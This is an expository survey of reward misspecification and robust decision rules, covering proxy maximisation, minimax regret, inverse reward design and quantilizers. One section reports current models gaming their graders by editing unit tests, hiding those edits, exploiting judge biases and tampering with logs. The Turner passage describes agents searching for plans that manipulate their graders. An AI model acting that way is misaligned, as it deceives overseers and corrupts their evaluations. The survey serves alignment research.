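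Neth proposes two replacements. One is Minimal Balance, which requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy cannot reach any of those states, because it puts every omitted feature at its floor. Neth supports the condition with an analogy to bargaining. If the features were people dividing a fixed sum, a fair settlement would not leave everyone who was absent from the negotiation with nothing.

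Actual Balance is stricter than Minimal Balance. It requires some omitted feature to be above its floor today, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor to be worse than today's state. This guarantees that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state with $y=0$ has a true utility above 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), although Minimal Balance holds there.

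Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. By the theorem, the omitted features end at their floors, and Actual Balance is the assumption that this outcome is worse than the current state. But it replaces an abstract condition on sets with a question people can argue about in a particular case, namely whether the proxy omits anything so important that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. It also needs only a ranking of states, whereas compactness depends on the utility scale.

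Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the difference in true utility between the best feasible state and the state that maximises the proxy. Here it is 2.40, so discovering and maximising the true utility is worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less utility than that. The actual proxy loss instead compares the proxy-maximising state with the starting state. It is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, when starting from (2, 2).

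All of this concerns the long run. Neth points out that the theorem gives no rate, and that outside events or a lack of control might keep a real system from ever reaching the end state.

### What happens if the designer assumes the worst

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the designer check the state at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. They first assumed that the system could take any path that raises the proxy. A designer who plans for the worst such path should switch the system off immediately and gain nothing, because however short the interval, some path raises the proxy slightly while destroying a feature the proxy omits very quickly.

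They called this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and then assumed that the system is efficient, meaning that it doesn't destroy resources. It may still reduce diversity, but only if doing so increases revenue. They needed this limit on the worst case to prove anything useful. With it, they showed that if the proxy counts the features with the highest sensitivities, any sufficiently small change that raises the proxy also raises true utility. The designer can keep raising true utility by updating the proxy before each change goes too far.

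A simpler remedy is to forbid any change in the omitted features. From (3, 3), a system that must hold $y$ at 3 can raise $x$ to 3.58, which gives a true utility of 6.58, 0.06 below the best possible. Neth objects that such remedies need information that designers usually lack. Designers use a proxy because some features are hard to measure, and a feature that nobody can measure is hard to hold constant. Updating the proxy requires knowing the sensitivities, and even stopping when things get worse requires a way to tell that they have.

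### How much information a safe proxy needs

A proxy can fail because it contains too little information about the true reward, even if it omits nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who sends a capable agent a proxy that scores outcomes regardless of how they came about. The agent knows its environment well and picks the policy that maximises the proxy, but the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the environment will make possible.

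They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy acts without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialised network will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the highest expected true reward that any such policy can achieve.

Suppose instead that a superintelligent robot maximised an uninformed reward, such as the output of a randomly initialised reward network. It would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, which might look nothing like the world we know. The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best expected true reward from maximising an uninformed reward. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where $\bar V$ is near zero and $V_0$ is well above it. A performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold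 $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V$ and $V_0$.

This also explains how optimising a proxy can be worse than doing nothing even if the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward. With independent errors, selecting by the proxy does at least as well on average as picking an outcome at random. But a random outcome can itself be worse than doing nothing, because it doesn't leave most of the present world in place as a random policy would.

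Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ must carry about the true reward $r^*$ to keep the expected true reward at or above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed reward. A capable agent that tries to bring about any particular outcome succeeds with probability at most $p$, averaged over environments.

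The divergence measures how much information the designer must provide to pick out a safe outcome, and $1/p$ is roughly the number of such outcomes needed. In a toy version of the model, every conceivable outcome carries one of a million labels, and the environment makes only the outcomes with one label attainable. The designer doesn't know which label it will be, so the top-scoring outcome under each label has to be safe, and the proxy needs information about the outcomes under all million labels.

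With invented values of $V^\dagger=0.5$ and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.01$, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be attained with a probability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. A proxy that meets this lower bound isn't necessarily safe, but 290 kilobytes is not a prohibitive amount of data.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is a full record of what the software will receive and do, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer would need millions or billions of them. But in their own analysis, the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one is. If one outcome in a billion is safe, identifying one takes about 30 bits. The bound becomes enormous only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily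 rare.

They might be, if the list of outcomes includes every conceivable sequence of observations, most of which are noise. But the theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about an almost identical one, which isn't how real preferences work. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes grouped into known cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and rewards are independent between cells. They argue that the number of fallbacks can stay just as large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This covers one simple form of generalisation, and they leave others to future work.

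Their other theorem is more encouraging. It concerns an agent that maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer may send, some proxy within that limit and some positive level of optimisation pressure give an expected true reward above $V_0$, so limited optimisation can beat doing nothing. The only condition is that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

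Limited capability can therefore be both safe and useful, though in a weak sense. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it provides no way to find them or to predict how large the gain will be. A designer with a given proxy may still apply too much pressure without noticing.

### Indifference compared with hostility

Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that maximises $-r^*$, the negative of the true reward. They expect it to do much worse than an agent that maximises an unrelated reward. The catastrophes they study lie above the primordial value, so even these are less severe than what a real enemy would cause.

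The next table shows how large the difference is in Neth's example. It gives the final true utility for three objectives, with the floor of both features set first at 0 and then at −10.

| Objective | Floors at 0 | Floors at −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the true utility, $x+y$ | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Maximise the proxy, $x$ | 4.25 | −5.7 |
| Minimise the true utility | 0 | −20 |

The proxy maximiser treats $y$, the feature the proxy omits, exactly as an adversary would, but an adversary would also drive $x$ to its lowest value. Calling the maximiser an adversary therefore describes its treatment of $y$ accurately but overstates the total damage, because the proxy includes $x$ and so maximising it still preserves $x$.

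That protection depends on the proxy including something valuable. Neth notes that the theorem about omitted features also applies when true utility depends on $x$ alone and the proxy is another feature, $y$, chosen because it has tended to correlate with $x$. As long as the two compete for the same budget, maximising $y$ drives $x$ to its minimum, which is what an adversary would choose. This also explains how a correlation can vanish under optimisation, because the system gets more of one feature by taking resources from the other.

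This affects which true rewards a planner should guard against. It is realistic to worry that the true reward values something the proxy ignores, but usually not that it is the negative of the proxy. A planner who guards against both will give up useful options because of a reward that nobody has reason to expect.

### Should the agent be searching for high grades at all?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that improving a maximiser's objective is the wrong approach. Many proposals combine an actor that suggests plans with a grader that scores them. If the actor's goal is to get the highest score, it will look for plans that the grader overrates, whatever the grader is supposed to measure. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, so he thinks it is better to avoid building agents that search for such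 plans.

Turner compares two children. One cares only about what his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. As they become more capable, the first child discovers what impresses his mother for bad reasons, and eventually how to manipulate her. The second may also make mistakes, but he isn't looking for them. If he realises a line of thought would only trick him into believing he was working hard, he has a reason to avoid it.

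Turner objects to making high ratings an agent's goal, and to searching all possible plans for the highest rating, because either one selects for the largest errors in the ratings. Turner doesn't object to an agent that compares a few plans and picks the one it rates highest. Using graders in training is also acceptable on this view, since scores can shape what an agent comes to care about without the agent caring about scores.

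*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model, such as one that grades or inspects it, when the helper directly provides its training signal. It is less likely to exploit a helper whose output has little to do with its goal, such as a tool that checks its internal workings. The danger also grows with the main system's abilities and its awareness of its own situation. Designers can therefore reduce the main system's incentive to exploit a grader, as well as make the grader harder to exploit.

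Critics replied that Turner had only moved the problem. To achieve remarkable things, an agent must choose remarkable plans, and those plans will be bad if it selects them by a slightly wrong criterion. Suppose designers want an agent to value diamonds but mistakenly reward it during training for producing pictures of diamonds, so it comes to value the pictures instead. The agent isn't trying to fool anyone, but from the designers' point of view it is exploiting an error. Considering only a few plans doesn't solve this by itself, because something must have selected those plans.

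Turner answered that values are robust to flaws in a way that graders aren't. A person who loses one of the many habits that make up a fondness for sweets is still fond of sweets. But if an agent searches every possible plan for the highest grade, one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result. There is already a gap between what the designers want and what they managed to convey, and an agent that aims at grades adds another, between the grade and the thing graded.

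The critics did not accept that two gaps must be worse than one, because that depends on how large the gaps are. A grader only needs to be good enough that this particular agent can't find its errors. Another critic thought the objection applied mainly to simple, fixed graders facing a huge range of plans, and much less to graders that learn and improve as the range widens.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies whether the proxy is an external grade or something the agent values for its own sake. An agent that values $x$, ignores $y$ and maximises will still drive $y$ to its minimum. Turner's proposal removes the incentive to deceive a grader, but it protects omitted features only if the agent's values don't act like a fixed function that it maximises. Turner, unlike the critics, believes they don't have to. Nobody has shown that this remains true of very capable agents, and the critics'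 diamond example doesn't show that it fails.

### Do current models exploit graders knowingly?

A model can benefit from a grading error without recognising it. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking in current models into four levels, according to what the model exploits. At the lowest level, models produce long, flattering or neatly formatted answers because these features tend to accompany high scores. At the next, a model guesses an answer and makes up the reasoning, which scores as well as a real derivation if the checker looks only at the answer. Training can produce both habits just by reinforcing whatever scored well.

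The higher levels are harder to describe as stumbling, because models there play to a judge's biases, hide their errors, or tamper with the tests, tools and logs that record their performance. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini when discussing agents that modify unit tests to do better on benchmarks. Neth cites 2025 work by Chen, Benton and colleagues as evidence that language models exploit rewards in coding and problem solving and obscure that they are doing so.

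A model that edits a test to pass it must have worked out that the test affects its score. If it also hides the edit, that suggests it distinguishes the score from the task, although training might have rewarded answers that didn't mention the trick. Wang and colleagues conclude from recent experiments that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can teach a model a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. That strategy can then spread to deception and survive later safety training. So at least some current models appear to exploit graders knowingly. This doesn't establish that most reward hacking is deliberate, and the most common, lowest-level kind doesn't need to be deliberate.

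A maximin adversary picks the true reward after seeing the policy. Reward hacking differs from this even when it is deliberate, because the proxy stays fixed while the optimiser searches for policies that exploit its weaknesses. Worst-case planning can still help, because a policy that scores well only by exploiting an error in the proxy will score badly under a reward without that error. The planner has to include such a reward in the uncertainty set.

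## Choosing a policy when the reward is known only to lie in a set

A policy can do well under one candidate reward and badly under another, so the planner needs both a list of candidates and a rule for combining the results. Different sensible rules can lead to different choices of policy.

Suppose the true reward is either $R_1$, if the proxy is right (probability 0.9), or $R_2$, if the proxy left something out (probability 0.1). The table gives invented values for three actions.

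| Action | Value under $R_1$ | Value under $R_2$ | Expected value | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −8 | 8.2 | −8 | 8 |
| Y | 7 | −1 | 6.2 | −1 | 3 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Expected value favours X. Maximin compares only the worst values and picks Z, which achieves nothing but can't do harm. Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available under the same reward. Under $R_1$ the best is X, so Y falls short by 3 and Z by 10. Under $R_2$ the best is Z, so X falls short by 8 and Y by 1. Minimax regret picks Y because its largest shortfall, 3, is the smallest of the three.

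Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, trace the worst-case rule to Abraham Wald in 1945, and regret to Leonard Savage, who introduced it in 1951 because Wald's rule seemed too conservative. Regan and Boutilier (2012) write in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that Savage suggested minimax regret but did not endorse it. Savage is better known for deriving expected utility maximisation from axioms of rational choice.

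The planner can also choose at random. Taking X with probability 0.2 and Y with probability 0.8 gives an expected regret of 2.4 under either reward, which is lower than Y's maximum regret of 3. The adversary knows these probabilities but not which action will come up. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) point out in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that hedging of this kind generally requires randomised policies. Randomising doesn't help under the other two rules here.

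Of the three rules, only expected value uses the probability of 0.9, and the exact figure doesn't matter as long as it is above 0.7, because X is then the best choice. Y is best between 0.125 and 0.7, and Z is best below 0.125. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who can give only a range of probabilities. It ranks each action by its lowest expected value over the range. If the probability of $R_1$ is between 0.8 and 0.95, the lowest expected values are 6.4 for X and 5.4 for Y, so the rule picks X. If the probability could be as low as 0.6, they are 2.8 and 3.8, so it picks Y. The rule is the same as maximin when the range is 0 to 1, and the same as ordinary expected value when the range is a single probability.

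### Why maximin needs a zero point

Adding 20 to every value under $R_2$ makes X worth 12, Y 19 and Z 20. The gaps between the actions stay the same, so this changes no preference. All three expected values rise by 2, and the regrets don't change. But the worst values of X, Y and Z are now 10, 7 and 0, so maximin switches from Z to X.

Maximin compares values under different rewards, but the preferences behind a reward function determine only how outcomes compare with each other. Adding the constant raised every policy's value under $R_2$, so the adversary now always picks $R_1$.

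One remedy is to choose a reference action and set its value to zero under every candidate reward. The next table shows the results with each action in turn as the reference.

| Reference action | Worst value of X | Worst value of Y | Worst value of Z | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −3 | −10 | X |
| Y | −7 | 0 | −7 | Y |
| Z | −8 | −1 | 0 | Z |

Maximin selects whichever action is the reference, because another action could beat it only by being better under every candidate reward, and none of these is. So a planner who uses maximin with a reference policy departs from that policy only for changes that are improvements under every candidate. That may be a sensible rule, but its caution comes as much from the choice of reference as from the adversary.

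The choice of zero point can even determine whether maximin protects an omitted feature. In Neth's example of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, suppose the true reward is either $x$ or $x+y$. Since $y$ can't be negative, $x$ is never greater than $x+y$, so the adversary always picks $x$. Maximin then maximises the proxy and drives beauty to zero, as a system certain of the proxy would. If we instead measure both rewards as changes from the starting state (3, 3), any loss of beauty lowers the plan's worst-case reward. Maximin then holds $y$ at 3 and raises $x$ to 3.58.

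The rules also require the rewards to be on a common scale. In the version with 20 added, halving every value under $R_2$ changes the maximin choice from X to Y, if we consider only unmixed choices. Multiplying the original $R_2$ values by 20 changes the expected-value choice from X to Y and the minimax-regret choice from Y to Z.

Minimax regret has its own weakness, because its ranking of two actions can change when another action becomes available. Adding an action W worth −20 under $R_1$ and 12 under $R_2$ raises the best available value under $R_2$ from 0 to 12, even though no rule considered here would choose W. The largest regrets of X, Y and Z become 20, 13 and 12, so minimax regret now ranks Z above Y.

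### Adversarial rewards as witnesses, and questions for the user

Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to sequential decisions. Their problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{R\in\mathcal{U}}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\big[J(\pi',R)-J(\pi,R)\big].$$

For a given policy $\pi$, the adversary chooses a reward $R$ in $\mathcal{U}$ and a rival policy $\pi'$ so that $\pi'$ outperforms $\pi$ under $R$ by as much as possible. Regan and Boutilier call such a reward a witness, since it is a case where $\pi$ would have been a poor choice. If the chosen policy attains the smallest possible maximum regret, $\delta$, and the true reward lies in $\mathcal{U}$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$.

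They solve the problem by building up a list of rewards from $\mathcal{U}$. One program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the rewards on the list. A second program searches all of $\mathcal{U}$ for the reward under which this policy has the greatest regret. If that regret exceeds the policy's maximum regret on the list, they add the reward to the list and repeat both steps. Otherwise, the policy has the smallest possible maximum regret over all of $\mathcal{U}$.

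The search for a witness takes a lot of computation because the adversary must solve its own planning problem. Computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every problem. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) saves time with a faster way to find the policies that are optimal under at least one candidate reward, which are the only ones that can serve as the adversary's rival. Regan and Boutilier relaxed the search, and the average error in minimax regret stayed well under 10% on small random problems.

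Regan and Boutilier reject letting the adversary pick a new reward at every step. This would be easier, but it gives the adversary too much power, because there is only one true reward, even if nobody knows what it is. Rigter and colleagues, who study uncertain costs and transitions, offer a compromise in which the adversary must keep its choice for $n$ steps. A larger $n$ reduces the policy's excess caution but takes longer to compute.

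The system can also use a witness to decide what to ask. Suppose it knows only that X is worth between −8 and 10, Y is worth between −1 and 7, and Z is worth 0. The values of X and Y can vary independently, so the largest regrets are 15 for X, 11 for Y and 10 for Z. Z is therefore the minimax-regret choice, and the witness is a reward under which X is worth 10. Because the witness depends on X's value, the system asks whether X is worth at least 1, the midpoint of its range. If the user says yes, X becomes the best choice, with a largest regret of 6; if the user says no, Y does, with a largest regret of 2.

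Regan and Boutilier choose each question this way, favouring state-action pairs whose rewards have wide ranges and which the chosen policy or its rival visits often. They tested the method on 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A program answered the questions using the true reward. On average, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions. The ranges still had 68% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty didn't matter to the decision.

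In a server-allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions about only 12% of the pairs. Questions chosen using maximin covered 68% of the pairs and produced worse policies. On the random problems, the regret-based system even had better worst-case values than the maximin systems after the first few questions, because its questions were more informative.

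Real users would make mistakes that the program did not. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, a 2026 paper, notes that minimax regret bounds the loss after the questions are asked, but gives no advance bound on how many will be needed. A bound for one set of available policies also doesn't generally carry over to another, which is a problem when the same preferences must guide more than one decision. The paper's method therefore tries to learn each person's utility weights, which remain usable when the options change.

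### Minimax regret over training situations

An adversary can choose situations instead of rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea against goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In the paper's main example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner scores almost as well as going to the cheese.

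In the theory of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, returns lie between 0 and 1. If the cheese is elsewhere in only one maze in a thousand, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that gets within 0.001 of the best average return can produce such a mouse. An adversary that maximises regret would keep presenting mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mixture of mazes. This holds because a policy that sees the whole maze could in principle be optimal in all of them, which makes the smallest possible maximum regret zero.

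They tested this in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse might learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes had few keys and many chests, but the test mazes had many keys and few chests. A mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would therefore waste time collecting more than it needed.

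The standard method trained on a fixed mixture of mazes, of which between 0.001% and 10% separated the two goals. The regret-based methods kept a store of mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those. One of them, ACCEL, also edited stored mazes to create similar ones. Estimating regret requires a value for the best possible return in a maze. The researchers used either the highest return the mouse had achieved in that maze or an exact solution.

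The standard method needed mazes that separate the goals to make up about 10% of the total in the corner and key worlds, and 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded when the share was 1%. ACCEL with exact solutions was robust in all three worlds, even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

In the key world, however, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than the standard method. In mazes with few chests, the mouse rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the estimates of the best possible return were too low. This lowered the estimated regret and made the adversary less likely to select these mazes, which would have corrected the mouse.

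Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that maximin can leave an agent with the wrong goal when even the best policy does badly in some situations. In a maze where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy scores zero. A maximin adversary can keep choosing that maze, from which the mouse learns nothing, but a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to choose it.

Their method assumes that the reward is right in the rare mazes the adversary finds, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. Liu and colleagues suggest applying minimax regret to the reward itself when designers don't know how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward.

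### The proxy as evidence about the true reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a reward function may be reliable only in the environments it was written for. It therefore treats the written function, or proxy, as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as a definition of it. It also assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in their test environment.

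Suppose each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses. Let $w$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the proxy's weights, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts when the robot follows the proxy in the test environment. The model is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns a prior over $w$ into a posterior. The exact calculation requires comparing the proxy with every other proxy the designer could have written, and solving a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it, in one version by pretending that the designer had demonstrated the proxy's behaviour $\beta$ times.

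If the designer tested the robot only on grass and dirt, a reward that penalises lava heavily would have led to the same behaviour in the test as one that ignores it. The posterior for the lava weight is therefore the same as the prior, even if the proxy gives lava a weight of zero.

Maximising expected reward would waste this information, because it means planning with the average weights. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 0.1, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava square, and the detour takes eight steps and avoids lava. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −5, 0 or 5, its average is 0, so the expected reward is −0.4 for the direct route and −0.8 for the detour. But the direct route scores −5.4 in the worst case, so a cautious robot takes the detour.

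Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled reward weights from the posterior and planned for the worst sample. They tried choosing one worst sample for the whole route and choosing a new one at every step. Choosing at every step gives the adversary more power, but it avoided lava more reliably. They think this is because a single sample then only has to assign a low reward to one type of terrain, not all of them at once.

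This kind of planning also needs a baseline that counts as zero reward, and they compared three. Giving the starting state zero reward makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Giving the average features from the test environment zero reward makes it try to reproduce what it would have encountered there. The third option scores a route relative to the other routes available under the same weights. In a preliminary comparison, the test-environment average worked best, probably because the new maps were similar to the old ones, but they expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features among the ways to compute a cautious policy.

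The experiments took place in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new maps were 5% lava. The main measure was how often the robot entered lava. In the simplest version, the robot could identify each type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed on the designer's map but disagreed about lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. A robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in these simple versions, while one that took the proxy literally could drive into it.

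In a harder version the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square and had no indicator for lava. The results were similar when the designer fitted the proxy directly to those numbers. Every method did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They recommend asking the designer further questions instead of relying on caution alone. Their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward, and their model of the designer doesn't allow for systematic mistakes.

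### When is it right to maximise a likely proxy?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argues that some behaviour that looks like a failure caused by Goodhart's law is actually optimal. He imagines a robot that can stand on a left, middle or right square. With probability 50.1% the true reward is 1 for each turn on the left, and with probability 49.9% it is 1 for each turn on the right. Going left and staying there forever gives the highest expected reward.

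A person who wanted the robot on the right, but didn't yet know which reward would turn out to be more likely, would prefer a robot that commits to one side, even though committing seems to ignore nearly half of the probability. A robot that alternates wastes turns in the middle, where it earns nothing under either reward.

Armstrong thinks we fear such extreme policies because we know things about our goals that this example leaves out. For example, goals usually have diminishing returns. Suppose the robot has ten hours to divide between the two sides, and value grows with the square root of the time spent on each. With the same probabilities, it should spend 5.02 hours on the left and 4.98 on the right. Compromises can also help. If another square were worth 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right one, its expected value would be 0.60, so the robot should go there instead of going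 left, which has an expected value of 0.50.

Neth's example shows that giving the correct reward even a modest probability can noticeably improve the result. If the true reward is $x+y$ with probability 0.1 and $x$ otherwise, the expected reward is $x+0.1y$. Maximising it within the budget gives $x=4.18$ and $y=0.86$. If the true reward turns out to be $x+y$, this choice is worth 5.05, compared with 4.25 from maximising $x$ alone. If $x+y$ had been given probability 0.5, the resulting choice would be worth 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64.

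Armstrong also warns that people's real goals are probably more complicated than the proxies, so a prior that favours simple rewards will give the real goals too little weight or none. He thinks solving this is probably the most important step. He adds that the planner can put most of its effort into rewards that are easy to satisfy, just because they reach larger numbers, so it should put the candidates on a comparable scale.

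If the prior includes all this, maximizing expected value can produce a cautious policy without an adversary. In the lava example, raising the probability of −5 to 0.4 and lowering the other two to 0.3 makes the average lava weight −0.5. The direct route then has an expected reward of −0.9, so the detour is better.

Nobody knows how to write a prior over rewards with diminishing returns with confidence, because the rate at which returns diminish is hard to infer. A wrong rate leads to milder versions of the same problem. Averaging over several rates doesn't remove it, because the candidate whose returns diminish most slowly comes to dominate the average. Suppose the value of $n$ units is equally likely to be $n$ or $\sqrt{n}$. At 10,000 units the candidates give 10,000 and 100, so 99% of the expected value comes from the one without diminishing returns.

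Choosing by expected value is most sensitive to the prior when mistakes would be worst. In the first table, a planner only has to judge whether the probability of $R_1$ is above 70% to choose between X and Y. If X were worth −800 under $R_2$ instead of −8, that threshold would rise to 99.6%, and few people could say whether the probability was 99.5% or 99.7%.

Maximin still requires a judgement about which candidate rewards belong in the set, though not about how probable each one is. Both approaches do better if the planner can learn more about the reward. Learning which reward is true would raise the expected value in the first table from 8.2 to 9.0, because the planner could take X under $R_1$ and Z under $R_2$.

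### The price of robustness and softer compromises

Robust optimisation accepts a worse result under the most likely values to protect against those values being wrong. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) studies this trade-off. In the first table, moving from X to Y lowers expected value by 2.0 and improves the worst case by 7. Moving from Y to Z lowers expected value by another 6.2 and improves the worst case by only 1.

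Bertsimas and Sim control how much reward a plan gives up for robustness by limiting how many quantities can be wrong at once. Suppose a plan depends on ten reward estimates, each of which could be too high by 1. An unrestricted adversary lowers the total by 10, while an adversary with a budget of three errors lowers it by 3. If each estimate is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, more than three will be wrong only 1.3% of the time. That figure doesn't hold for a plan that the system selected because the estimates were high.

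Another compromise is to combine the average with the bad cases. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, do this for uncertainty about how actions change the state, but the same formula works for a list of candidate rewards:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[J]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[J].$$

The last term, conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst cases, which have total probability $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.8$, the worst fifth of cases for X consists of $R_2$, which has probability 0.1, and another 0.1 of probability from $R_1$. X averages 1 over those cases, and Y averages 3. At $\lambda=0.25$, X scores higher than Y, 6.4 to 5.4. At $\lambda=0.75$, Y scores higher, 3.8 to 2.8. Z scores 0 for every $\lambda$.

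Lobo and colleagues prove that this criterion equals the lowest expected return over a limited set of probability distributions, which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Soft robustness therefore keeps the adversary but limits how far it can move the probabilities from the planner's beliefs. In our example, at $\lambda=0.75$, the adversary can raise the probability of $R_2$ from 0.1 to at most 0.4. The choice of policy still depends on where each reward's zero point is set, since adding 20 to every policy's return under $R_2$ would change the choice back to X.

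*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies the same compromise to unknown rewards inferred from demonstrations. It reports better overall performance than a maximin method or one that ignored risk. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extends the method to continuous states and actions, and reports significant gains over other imitation methods when few demonstrations leave the reward very ambiguous. Both methods reduce the harm from uncertainty about the reward, but they still need a prior probability distribution over rewards.

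The size of the set is also a problem when the estimates come from modern machine learning. Kurtz and van Parys describe predictions that are usually accurate but whose only provable error bound is enormous. A set that is certain to contain the true reward must then be so large that the worst-case guarantee is worthless.

Minimising maximum regret doesn't always help, as they show with the problem of placing a service hub when customers' locations are uncertain. In one instance, the hub that minimised maximum regret had higher costs than one chosen by trusting the prediction, both when the prediction was right and in the worst case. They propose comparing a decision's worst-case cost with that of a planner who knew how large the prediction error could be, and keeping the gap small for every possible error size. In their experiments, this gave a better trade-off between average and worst-case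 performance.

A learned reward model often has the same problem, since it can be accurate on ordinary behaviour without any useful bound on its error elsewhere. Designers may still be able to measure its average error or its correlation with the true reward under a reference policy, and use that measurement to limit which rewards the adversary can choose.

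## Quantilizers: the best response to a bound on average error

Suppose designers have checked a proxy against ordinary behaviour and found that its average error is at most $e$. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), showed that if a planner knows only this bound and an adversary chooses where the error lies, the planner's best response is a quantilizer. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction $q$ of this reference behaviour, ranked by proxy reward.

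MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might crash the market if doing so made money. A quantilizer whose reference policy is a model of human traders would probably pick one of the better actions a human trader might take.

### Where the adversary puts the error

Take a single decision. Let $\tilde R(a)$ be the proxy score of action $a$, $R(a)$ its true reward, and $c(a)=\tilde R(a)-R(a)$ the amount by which the proxy overrates it. Taylor's uncertainty set contains every true reward that satisfies

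$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,|c(a)|\;\le\; e.$$

The adversary never makes an action better than its proxy score, because that would use up part of the error budget and help the planner. So we can assume that $c(a)$ is never negative. With $L(a)=\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ for the density ratio, the planner's expected loss is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,L(a)\,c(a)\;\le\; e\,\max_a L(a).$$

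The adversary reaches this limit by putting all of the error on the action with the largest density ratio. A policy's guaranteed true reward is therefore its average proxy score minus $e$ times its largest density ratio.

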